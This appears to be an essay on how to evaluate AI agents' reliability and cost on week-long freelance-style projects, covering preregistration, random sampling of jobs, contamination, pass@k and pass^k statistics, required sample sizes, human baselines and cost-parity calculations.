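The success rate also depends on which problems are on the list. Leech and colleagues report that the release covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate of 9%, even though OpenAI may not have tried all 500. Someone whose problem resembles those 500 might reasonably expect better odds than 9%.

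Even when the number of attempts is known, the most famous results can be unrepresentative. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and the average result used about three hours of computing on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. But Constantin reports that two results didn't follow the standard procedure, including the one that attracted the most attention, an advance on the Riemann zeta function. Removing both leaves the rate at 9%, but the zeta result doesn't show what the model does with one prompt and three hours.

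### Preregistration in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have dealt with selection for decades. A trial of a heart drug can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking good on each of ten independent measures, it has a 40% chance of looking good on at least one. Researchers who pick their main measure after seeing the data will therefore often find an apparent benefit even when the drug doesn't work.

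Preregistration removes this choice. In a clinical trial, researchers file a public record before enrolling the first patient. It lists the treatment, the kind and number of patients, and the primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked. The US government opened its register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005. Psychologists file similar plans, and some psychology journals offer "registered reports", in which editors review the plan and agree to publish the study whatever the results.

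Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%), when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance. This requirement may not explain the whole drop, since ordinary care for heart patients was also improving, which makes it harder for a new drug to add any benefit. But the drop is large enough to cast doubt on any field where people choose what to report after seeing the results.

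Researchers testing an agent would be switching outcomes if they planned to measure whether the shop's owner accepts the booking system but, after the owner refused it, reported that the system passed 97% of its automatic tests.

### How to draw the projects

A preregistered test of agents needs a sampling frame, which is the full list of projects that evaluators could pick. A good one for week-long work would be all the jobs of 30 to 50 hours that clients post on a freelance marketplace in a given month. The evaluators would draw projects from it at random. The Remote Labor Index takes its fixed list of real projects from freelancers' past work and filters them, so it isn't a random sample of what clients want.

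A registration for such a test might look like this:

| What to fix | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | All jobs posted on one marketplace in March that an independent expert puts at 30 to 50 hours | Picking projects that suit the agent |
| Exclusions | Physical work, illegal work, clients who refuse to take part | Dropping projects because they look hard |
| Draw | Ten eligible jobs a week for four weeks, chosen with public lottery numbers | Picking favourites |
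| Agent | One model version, one scaffold, one set of settings | Trying several and reporting the best |
| Budget | The same limit on money and running time for every job | Spending more when a run is going well |
| Attempts | One per job | Publishing the best of several |
| Success rule | The client accepts the first delivery, and nobody intervened | Redefining success afterwards |
| Analysis | Accepted jobs divided by jobs drawn | Leaving out awkward failures |

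The evaluators use the lottery so that nobody can influence the draw. Each week they number the eligible jobs in the order in which clients posted them and publish the list. After the lottery, a program that they published with the plan uses the winning numbers to select ten jobs. Anyone can rerun the program to check that it selects the same ten. Because the draw is weekly, clients don't have to wait until the end of the month for someone to start.

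Hours are harder to set in advance, because nobody knows how long a job takes until someone has done it. The expert has to estimate the hours from the brief before the draw. If freelancers do some of the drawn jobs for comparison, their times will show how far off the estimates for those jobs were.

#### Exclusions and dropouts

Written exclusions are unavoidable, but they change what the result means. Suppose clients post 600 jobs in the frame, the rules exclude 240, and the evaluators draw 40 from the remaining 360. Six clients withdraw before work starts. The agent does the other 34 jobs, and clients accept 20.

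If clients withdraw six of 40 projects and the agent completes 20 of the other 34, the company will want to report a success rate of 59%. That is fair if the withdrawals had nothing to do with the agent's chances, but clients with complicated projects may be quicker to back out. The evaluators can instead report a range, from 50% if the agent would have failed all six withdrawn projects to 65% if it would have completed them all.

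None of these figures covers the 240 excluded jobs. If the agent couldn't have done any of them, completing 59% of eligible jobs means completing about 35% of all week-long jobs on the marketplace. Both numbers are useful, but a headline about "freelance work" should use the 35% figure. Neither number applies to work that companies never give to strangers.

#### Bad luck in the draw

A fair selection of projects can still be uninformative. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives an example from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six new problems. Systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five, which turned out to be no harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything an AI system had solved, so the contest could show very little about progress between those two levels of difficulty.

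A random draw might, by chance, select only logo design jobs, and the result would not show whether agents can build booking systems. A larger draw makes this less likely. Evaluators can also divide the list of eligible jobs beforehand, for example by type of work and estimated hours, and draw some jobs from each group.

### Have evaluators done this with AI?

No well-known test of agents on open-ended, week-long work seems to have met all these conditions. The closest examples are in mathematics, where several groups have settled on the problems before the attempts began.

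For First Proof, eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave AI systems a week to solve them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten, so readers knew from the start how many problems it had attempted. The score was still uncertain because people had to decide which proofs were right, and OpenAI reduced its initial claim of six solutions to at least five. OpenAI said it hoped to discuss a more rigorous experiment with the organisers.

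*FrontierMath Erdős* removes that uncertainty. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, and the problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proofs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) also specifies the working conditions for a related benchmark: the tools each model receives, an output limit of one million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and four runs per problem.

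These tests solve the denominator problem well. However, experts chose the problems because they were interesting, not at random, and the tests rely on a computer or a mathematician being able to check the answers. A test of week-long projects could also use a fixed list and a fixed budget, but clients would have to judge the results.

### Forecasts and bets

People who disagree about AI sometimes write down in advance what would prove them wrong. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI claims, made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. One task, which comes close to a long software project, is to reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language specification or by talking to a non-expert.

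That wording is much better than a vague prediction, but optimists and pessimists could still each find a program whose success or failure supports their view. "Reliably" has no percentage attached, few human programmers could promise 10,000 lines without a bug, and nobody has said who will choose the specifications.

A forecasting question about week-long projects could avoid this by specifying a procedure. It might ask whether, before the end of 2027, clients will accept at least 60% of an agent's first deliveries on randomly drawn jobs of 30 to 50 hours, under a plan published before the draw. It should also say what happens if nobody runs the test. Cancelling the question would be better than resolving it to "no", which would make forecasters bet partly on whether someone will pay for the experiment. Forecasts tied to a single benchmark have a similar weakness. For part of 2026, nobody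 could have settled a bet on a 40-hour time horizon, because METR's tasks were too short to measure one reliably.

### Has the agent seen the answer?

Random selection doesn't prevent contamination, which happens when an agent has seen a task, or something very close to it, before the test. If an agent succeeds on 30% of new projects but 95% of those it has seen before, and a third of the test projects are contaminated, its measured success rate will be about 52% instead of 30%.

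A test project can reach an agent most directly through its training data. Kapoor and colleagues note that tasks from prominent benchmarks often leak into this data, either word for word or as close paraphrases. Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test without copying any of them, and some evaluation platforms also serve as training platforms. An agent with web access can search for a solution during the run, and the same test becomes easier every year as more material appears online. Evaluators who publish full logs so that others can check them are also publishing a worked solution. They should therefore use each published project only once.

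There are three main ways to find projects that the agent hasn't seen:

| Source of projects | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks that evaluators keep and reuse | The same projects can track progress over several years | Each run usually sends the brief to the company that hosts the model, and readers can't inspect the tasks |
| Freshly commissioned tasks | The task didn't exist during training, and evaluators can ask for rare kinds of work | The writers know it is for a test, and there may be no client who needs the result |
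| Real jobs posted after the developer froze the model | The job didn't exist during training, and a client needs it | Very similar jobs may already be online, and the mix changes from month to month |

Real jobs seem the best choice, since a client who needs the work is also the best judge of it. The evaluators should use jobs that date from after the developer froze the model, not just after its advertised "knowledge cutoff", because training can continue past that cutoff.

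Finding similar work online is less of a problem here than it would be in an exam. A sensible freelancer might adapt free booking software for the bicycle shop, and an agent that does the same saves the client money. It would be different if the agent found the evaluators' notes on how to judge the project, or a finished system already built for this very shop. A workable rule is to allow anything a freelancer could legally find and use, and to search the logs afterwards for anything else. Cutting off web access would prevent cheating but make many ordinary projects impossible.

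Evaluators can estimate how much contamination matters by also giving the agent some jobs of the same type and estimated length from before the freeze. If it does much better on those, it has probably seen some of them. A small difference could just mean clients have started asking for harder work.

### Does fixing the projects spoil them?

Preregistration may not suit open-ended work. Agents improve so quickly that projects chosen in January could be too easy by the summer. Evaluators also have to specify in advance exactly what counts as success, which could push them towards tasks that a program can score. The test might then be rigorous but use the wrong kind of project. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for.

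Evaluators can avoid most of this difficulty by registering the rule for drawing the projects instead of the projects themselves. In February, for example, they can publish a plan for drawing projects from the jobs that clients will post in March. The success rule can be exact without describing the work. "The client accepts the first delivery" applies to a booking system, a set of architectural drawings or a short film, and it leaves the worker free to decide details such as how long a brake repair slot should last in the booking system.

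Commissioned projects have to be written before the test, so the evaluators need to keep the briefs secret and show afterwards that they didn't change them. Before the run, they can publish a cryptographic hash of each brief, which is a short code computed from its file. Changing even a comma would produce a different code, and nobody can recover the brief from the code. The evaluators add a long random string to the file before computing the hash, so that nobody can guess a short brief and check the guess against the code. After the run they publish the file, and anyone can confirm that it matches the code.

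A company could exploit a published selection rule. If it knows the test will use jobs posted on a freelance marketplace in March, it could ask friends to post easy ones. To make this harder, the test might include only jobs from clients who had used the marketplace before the evaluators announced the plan. The company could also train its agent on thousands of old freelance jobs. That is fair if the claim is about freelance jobs, because the training would help real clients too, but it makes the result weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

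Preregistration can still leave room for exploration. Medical researchers report unexpected findings and label them as such, and a company can do the same with an agent's remarkable run.

The remaining way to cheat is to register ten tests and report only the one that went well. The plans need to go into a public register that keeps every entry, as plans for medical trials do, so that anyone who reads the successful report can also find the nine plans without results. A private registration that is timestamped and revealed later doesn't prevent this selective reporting.

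## How many projects and attempts are needed to show reliability?

Three successful projects are too few to show reliability, even if the company publishes its plan, draws the projects by lottery and has clients accept all three. An agent that fails half the time would still pass all three in one test out of eight. The lottery stops the company from picking easy projects, but the test needs more projects to make a lucky pass unlikely.

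### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a project succeeds, while pass^k (read as "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, then:

pass@4 = 1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 94%

pass^4 = 0.5^4 ≈ 6%

The same agent can therefore look nearly perfect or nearly useless. Pass@k suits work where a program can pick out the successful attempt, such as code with good tests. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for jobs like customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request properly every time. They ran each task n times, counted the successes c, and calculated what share of all possible groups of k runs contained only successes:

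pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, both runs succeeded in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so pass^2 for that task is 54%. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, handled about 61% of retail requests correctly in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

### What an average can hide

If GPT-4o had been 61% likely to succeed on every request, its pass^8 would have been 2%. Its actual pass^8 was much higher because some requests were easier for it than others.

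An average score doesn't show how reliable an agent is. Suppose two agents each succeed in 40% of their attempts. One always succeeds on the same 40% of projects and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 40% chance of success on every project.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 40% |
| pass@3 | 40% | 78.4% |
| pass^3 | 40% | 6.4% |

The bicycle shop's owner should hire someone else if the steady agent fails to build the booking system, but rerunning the erratic agent after a failure is worthwhile, provided the owner can tell that it failed.

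Real agents fall between perfectly steady and perfectly erratic. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on the 500 software fixes in SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs per fix in each of twelve set-ups. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts. Its rate of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) was 52.9%, and its rate of succeeding in all five (pass^5) was 15.5%. Both rates would have been 34.4% for an agent that always got the same result on a given fix, and 88% and 0.5% for one with a 34.4% chance of success on every attempt at every fix.

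Runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and went on to try different solutions, even at a setting that should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. The models were open and well behind today's best, and the strongest varied least from run to run.

An agent's overall score can also stay stable while its results on individual tasks vary widely. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each of 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times. Its overall scores varied only modestly, but it solved 47 tasks at least once and only 14 all three times. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another.

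### Are agents becoming more reliable?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Princeton researchers ran each agent five times on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed the data format, and made tools fail at random. They then calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

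One of these, outcome consistency, distinguishes the steady agent from the erratic one:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.04. With only five runs per task, though, luck inflates the score, so an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

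Over 24 months of model releases, agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Their reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely at all on general-assistant tasks. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Two shop owners could therefore get different results by describing the same booking system differently, which is another reason to test agents with many clients.

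Reliability differs from capability because two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in whether anyone can predict their failures. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the distinction disappears for an agent that always succeeds, since it is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic work.

These results show that average scores can rise without a matching rise in reliability. We can't infer from them how reliable today's best agents are on week-long projects, because the tasks were much shorter, the team used one scaffold per benchmark, and several stronger models have come out since.

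### How many projects does it take?

Suppose clients accept every project in a test. To be 95% confident that the agent's true success rate is above some level p, the test must be long enough that an agent at exactly p would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

p^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

Here n is the number of independent projects. The same reasoning gives the numbers needed when the agent fails once or twice:

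| Claim about the true success rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |

METR's figure of 98%, for work where failures are serious and hard to spot, would take 149 projects without a failure.

Before they start, evaluators have to set both the number of projects and the number of failures they will allow. If a company plans 14 projects, sees one fail and then extends the test to 22, it has given itself a second chance to pass.

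Small tests can also reject good agents. An agent that succeeds on 90% of projects has only a 23% chance of completing 14 in a row, so it would usually fail a 14-project test that allows no failures. A test with 90 projects that allows up to 11 failures is much better at distinguishing this agent from one with a true success rate of 80%. The 90% agent would pass 81% of the time, and the 80% agent only 4% of the time.

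If clients accept 32 of 40 projects, the measured rate is 80% and the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 91%. The company can say that its agent succeeds more than half the time, but it hasn't shown that the true rate is above 80%. The Remote Labor Index also has too few long projects for a precise estimate. If Claude Fable 5.2 really did succeed on about 18 of the roughly 43 projects that are at least a week long, the interval would run from roughly 27% to 58%, which is too wide to tell whether its true success rate on such projects is above or below half.

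### Why not repeat one project?

Running the bicycle shop project 29 times is much easier than finding 29 clients. But 29 successes would show that the agent is very good at that project, and would be hardly any evidence about whether it can draw up plans for an architect. The steady agent in the earlier example would get a perfect score if the chosen project were one of the 40% it can do.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent projects that a set of repeated attempts is worth:

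effective number = n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of projects, m is the number of attempts at each, and ρ is how strongly the results of attempts at the same project agree. ρ is 0 if the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if every attempt at a project ends the same way. If ρ is 0.6, eight attempts at each of five projects give about as much information as single attempts at 7.7 different projects. Using those 40 attempts on 40 different projects would give about five times as much.

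Different projects can also be too similar. In a note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) sorts its roughly 230 tasks into about 80 families of related tasks. Booking systems for 29 bicycle shops would form one family, and an agent that can build one can probably build most of the others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, warns that even the ranking of agents can change with the tasks sampled, their difficulty and the judge used.

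A client with one project wants to know how likely the agent is to succeed at the first attempt. Evaluators can estimate this most efficiently by having the agent attempt many randomly drawn projects once each. Repeated attempts at the same project matter more to a web agency that sells similar booking systems every week, or to anyone deciding whether to run a failed project again. Evaluators could meet both needs by drawing 90 projects and having the agent attempt ten of them three times each. Experts would have to judge the extra versions, since a shop has no use for three booking systems.

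### Can one run reveal more than a pass or a fail?

Week-long projects are expensive, so it makes sense to examine how an agent succeeded as well as whether it did. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the 47 tasks with enough successes, it compared each run with a map of working approaches, built by merging several other successful runs. Agents lost marks for getting stuck in loops, repeating failed actions or skipping checks.

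Of 1,136 successful runs, 122 (10.7%) scored so low that the team called them "lucky passes". These fell into five groups:

| How the agent passed | Runs |
|---|---|
| Kept trying similar changes until one worked | 42 |
| Made a partial fix that the tests failed to catch | 41 |
| Made a short fix and never checked it | 19 |
| Used an unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Searched for a long time without focus | 5 |

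The share of successes that were lucky ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Models that succeeded more often didn't always have a lower share. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those successes were lucky.

"Lucky" is too harsh a word for some of these runs. The 15 unusual solutions were valid, and trial and error is reasonable when failed attempts do little harm, though it would be a bad way to test a booking system that emails real customers. The 41 partial fixes are more worrying because they look like failures that the tests missed.

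How an agent works is also some evidence of whether it will succeed. Given one successful and one failed run, a score built from the same kind of signals ranked the successful one higher about 77% of the time. So if an agent completes a week-long project after days of repeated guesswork, readers should be less confident that it would succeed again. But the score is wrong too often for a close reading of a few runs to replace a larger sample.

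### What success rate is good enough?

METR uses 50% and 80% success levels partly because of limits on what it can measure. It says a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The success rate of human freelancers is a more practical guide to how reliable an agent should be.

Jørgensen's *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace* analysed 785,325 small software projects from 2001 to 2012 on vWorker, a site where clients hired freelancers and small firms. Of these projects, 11.1% were cancelled. If projects that clients rated "poor" or worse also count as failures, 14.0% failed and about 86% succeeded.

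Those jobs cost only $146 on average, and the odds of failure doubled with each tenfold increase in price. At the Remote Labor Index's average of about $22 an hour, a 40-hour project would cost $880. If a $146 job fails 14% of the time, an $880 job would fail about 22% of the time. This is a rough estimate from old data, but it suggests that freelancers succeed on a little under 80% of week-long software jobs. Jørgensen also cites a survey in which 26% of software projects failed, where failure included missed budgets and schedules as well as poor quality.

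Freelancers might do worse than this under the rules for agents. On vWorker they could talk to the client throughout, whereas an agent in the test must satisfy the client with its first delivery. In 43% of the projects, the client and freelancer had worked together before, which cut the odds of failure to about a sixth. Some clients also rated work "good" or "very good" when their comments showed they disliked it. On the other hand, some of the cancelled projects probably failed because of the client.

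An 80% success rate therefore seems a sensible minimum for calling an agent reliable at week-long freelance work. A 50% rate would probably be well below the human standard, while a general requirement of 98% would disqualify most freelancers. Requiring 98% makes sense for work where clients would demand it of people too.

Evaluators could also drop the fixed threshold and compare agents with people. The LessWrong forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for this approach and looks for the task length at which an agent's success rate falls below people's. The result depends heavily on how well the people do. METR's human workers had weak incentives to finish the longest tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on those tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon drops to 35.9 minutes.

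Having well-paid freelancers do projects from the same draw would be better. This requires a larger sample because chance affects both groups' results. If freelancers succeed on 80% of projects and the agent on 60%, each group needs about 80 projects for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The kind of failure matters as well as the rate. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work. If the agent tells the bicycle shop's owner on Wednesday that it can't connect the payment account, the owner can still hire a freelancer before the season starts. A report should therefore include the number of failures that the agent itself disclosed.

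### What would a proper sample cost?

Human labour can easily be the largest expense. Timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work. If specialists cost $300 an hour, including recruitment and management, the labour would cost almost $1 million. This helps explain why, in January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

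A test that compares agents with freelancers needs only one freelancer per project. The table shows the cost for 40-hour projects at the Remote Labor Index's average rate and at the specialist rate. The two agent costs it uses are $150, the largest budget per project in the July tests on that index, and about $20,000, which Kapoor and colleagues report for Anthropic's C compiler.

| Projects | Freelancers' hours | Freelancers, $22 to $300 an hour | Agent, $150 to $20,000 a project |
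|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 560 | $12,000 to $168,000 | $2,100 to $280,000 |
| 29 | 1,160 | $26,000 to $348,000 | $4,400 to $580,000 |
| 90 | 3,600 | $79,000 to $1.1 million | $13,500 to $1.8 million |

A test with 90 projects would therefore cost about $90,000 to $2.9 million, plus experts' fees for checking the work. A large AI company could easily afford this, but many university groups could not.

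Evaluators can reduce the bill without weakening the result. If the plan allows 11 failures, they can stop at the twelfth, which an agent with a 50% success rate would reach after about 24 projects. If they only want to show that the agent's success rate is above 80%, they need just a few of the freelancers, to check that the projects take about 40 hours. Real clients can also pay for the work they accept.

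### What can a single run show?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance, not for finding the most an agent can do. Most evaluators can't afford hundreds of repeats when each run costs thousands of dollars.

Kapoor and colleagues also value single runs as early warnings. A task an agent can complete only under favourable conditions today may soon be routine, and a demonstration gives people time to prepare. They told Apple about their agent's published app four weeks before making the result public, because similar agents could flood the App Store with submissions. Even a low success rate would matter, since an agent that gets 5% of its apps approved could publish 50 by submitting 1,000.

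This is a good argument for using single runs to show feasibility, but they are weak evidence of reliability. One success, even on a project named in advance, shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 5%. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators also report pass@k for a large k, or the success rate for a given budget, when they can afford to.

A single failure is also weak evidence that an agent can't do the work, because one that succeeds on 80% of projects will still fail one demonstration in five.

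## Must the agent be as cheap as a human worker?

Researchers disagree about whether the cost of a successful run matters. Some think it doesn't, because an expensive run still shows that the agent can do the project, and a run that only a rich company can afford this year may soon be cheap. Kapoor and colleagues want to measure the most an agent can do, so they give it a large enough budget to work around incidental failures.

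Others reply that even an agent that usually fails can succeed if someone pays for enough attempts. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher Toby Ord gave an example of lavish spending in which a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model used a lot of computing power on a task that he thinks a person would do for less than $5.

The first group is right about feasibility. A company that only wants to show that its agent can do a project may spend any amount, but it should publish the total, including what it spent on failed attempts. It also needs a way to identify the good result without a person picking it out. The second group is right about substitution, because an agent can't replace a freelancer at a price no client would pay. To support a claim of substitution, the company must show cost parity, meaning that an accepted project costs no more from an agent than from a person, including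 the cost of checking.

### The cost of an accepted project

Suppose each attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and the client accepts it with probability p. The client pays c + v for the first attempt whatever happens. With probability 1 − p the client rejects it and is back at the start, facing the same expected cost E again:

E = (c + v) + (1 − p) · E

E = (c + v) / p

This assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of acceptance, and that the client keeps trying until one succeeds.

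Suppose an agent costs $300 per attempt and has a 40% chance of acceptance, while a freelancer costs $2,000 (40 hours at $50 an hour) and has a 95% chance.

| Cost of checking one delivery | Accepted project from the agent | Accepted project from the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $750 | $2,105 |
| $200 | $1,250 | $2,316 |
| $500 | $2,000 | $2,632 |
| $936 | $3,090 | $3,090 |
| $1,500 | $4,500 | $3,684 |

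The agent is cheaper than the freelancer only if checking costs less than about $936 per attempt, or a little over six hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour. If the client trusts the freelancer enough to skip checking their work, checking the agent's work must cost less than $542.

Cheaper computing would raise the limit less than a higher acceptance rate could. If the agent were free, the limit would rise from $936 to $1,455. If it still cost $300 but clients accepted 60% of its work, the limit would rise to $2,614.

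The independence assumption is doubtful, because agents tend to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. A client whose agent has just failed may therefore do better to hire a person than to try the agent again. If checking costs $200, trying the agent once and hiring the freelancer if it fails costs about $1,890 on average. That is less than the $2,316 for hiring the freelancer from the start, but much more than the $1,250 in the table. Repeated failures reduce the client's savings but leave the limit on checking at $936, because one attempt is worthwhile whenever c + v is less than p times the cost of getting the project from a person.

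The Remote Labor Index allows a rough calculation with real prices. Its projects cost $632.60 on average when professionals did them. In July, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and matched the professional 15.8% of the time, so if it used the whole budget, each success cost about $950, excluding the cost of checking. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3%, the same spending would come to $363 per success, and the agent would be cheaper than the professional if checking cost less than about $190. Both figures assume that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones.

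### Paying for several attempts at once

Instead of trying again after each failure, a client could order four versions and choose the best. At 40% each, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 87%. But the client pays for all four and has to check all four, even if the first was fine. With checking at $200, an accepted project costs:

4 · ($300 + $200) / 0.87 ≈ $2,300

Ordering four versions at once costs almost as much as the freelancer's $2,316. Nearly $920 of that pays for human labour, compared with $500 when the client checks one version at a time and stops at the first good one. The client may still prefer to order four at once if the shop opens on Monday.

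Software can make the choice cheaply when good tests exist. For open-ended work, a person would still need to check the choice, because the AI judge tried on the Remote Labor Index was far too lenient.

Careless checking makes an agent look cheaper than it is. Suppose that 40% of the agent's deliveries are good, and that clients accept 90% of good work and 30% of bad. Clients then accept 54% of deliveries, and the apparent cost of an accepted project falls from $1,250 to $926. But a third of the accepted projects are bad. If each of those later costs the client $3,000, the damage averages $1,000 per accepted project. For a freelancer whose work is good 95% of the time, the average damage is about $50.

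### What to include in the bill

An honest account would cover at least these costs, for the agent and for the people compared with it where they apply:

| Cost | What to count |
|---|---|
| Tokens | All the text the model reads and writes, including while it waits |
| Setup | The hours people spend on accounts, equipment and the brief |
| Failed runs | Every attempt at the project, including abandoned ones |
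| Tools | Software licences, rented machines and paid services |
| Checking | The client's time and any expert's fee |
| Delay | What the client loses while waiting, including for a second attempt |
| Damage | Repairs, refunds and other harm from faults |

In CRUX #1, an experiment in which an agent published an app in Apple's App Store, the cost depended heavily on what was counted. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building the app and the rest on checking for Apple's decision. Counting only the $25 would understate the project's cost by a factor of 40. Much of the waiting cost was probably avoidable, since a simple timer could have woken the agent less often. The agent also found ways to use fewer tokens without being asked.

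The $1,000 also leaves out about eight hours of human setup. At $150 an hour, the setup would cost $1,200, more than the agent's bill, although a company publishing a hundred apps could spread much of that cost across them.

The headline figure for GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot software was $120,000, which covered only AI use. One engineer working full time at $150 an hour for the 14 and a half weeks it took would add $87,000, and two hours of review for each of the 128 batches of changes would add another $38,000. On those assumptions, the rewrite cost about twice the headline figure. It may still have been a bargain, but any comparison with a team's salaries should use the full cost.

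Readers also can't guess the cost of a run from how impressive it is. Reported costs in the open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relationship to difficulty.

### What OpenAI spends on agents

OpenAI has published some of the best figures on how much a company uses agents alongside its own staff. In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen puts the figure for the heaviest users at $23,000 a day. Both figures use list prices, which are what an outside customer would pay.

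$2,400 would buy two eight-hour days of human work at $150 an hour, or one at $300. So at list prices, a typical researcher's agents cost about as much as one or two extra specialists. The comparison probably favours agents more for OpenAI, because running its own models should cost it less than the list price and its researchers may well earn more than $300 an hour.

Usage is also growing fast. In its September report, OpenAI put median spending at just over $600 a day. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson fitted a trend to the company's data. If spending grew at that rate, it would quadruple in two months, faster than salaries could plausibly rise.

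None of this establishes cost parity, because it doesn't show how much finished work the money bought. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, but The Rundown AI points out that running time is weak evidence of quality. OpenAI's estimated success rate of 35% on jobs of four to eight hours is a better guide to the value of a single attempt. If such a job takes a researcher 5.7 hours, it would cost about $850 at $150 an hour. Trying an agent first then saves money only if the attempt and the checking cost less than 35% of that, or about $300. An hour of checking at the same rate would cost half that amount.

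Companies may also want agents that cost more than people. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team of ten gave up four people and the other six each used $2,400 of computing a day, the agents would cost $3,600 a day for each person lost, which is more than a day's work from a specialist at $300 an hour. The respondents were trading headcount, not money, but a laboratory in a race could sensibly pay extra for speed, though the bicycle shop probably couldn't.

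### Are agents getting cheaper?

For week-long projects, the cost of agents relative to people matters more than the total cost, since a longer project costs more whoever does it. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord calculated a cost per hour of human work by dividing what an agent needed to spend to reach its 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon.

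Ord read these costs off a METR chart in which a human software engineer cost $120 an hour. xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its cheapest and $13 near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 was the most expensive, at $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, and it would fail half of them.

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If they were, agents would be able to do week-long work some time before anyone could afford to use them for it. But the chart covered few models, and Ord suspected that it overstated the prices of OpenAI's models, which METR had estimated from an older model's prices.

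The method probably overstates costs too. An agent's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, and those need a large budget. Dividing the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours makes the agent look expensive. METR's records of individual runs suggest that successful runs near the horizon typically cost only a few per cent of what a person would, with no upward trend across successive leading models. Successful runs may be cheaper than failed ones, but the difference is large enough that an agent could fail many times and still cost less than a person. The cost of checking the work, which those records don't include, could use up more of that difference than the failures would.

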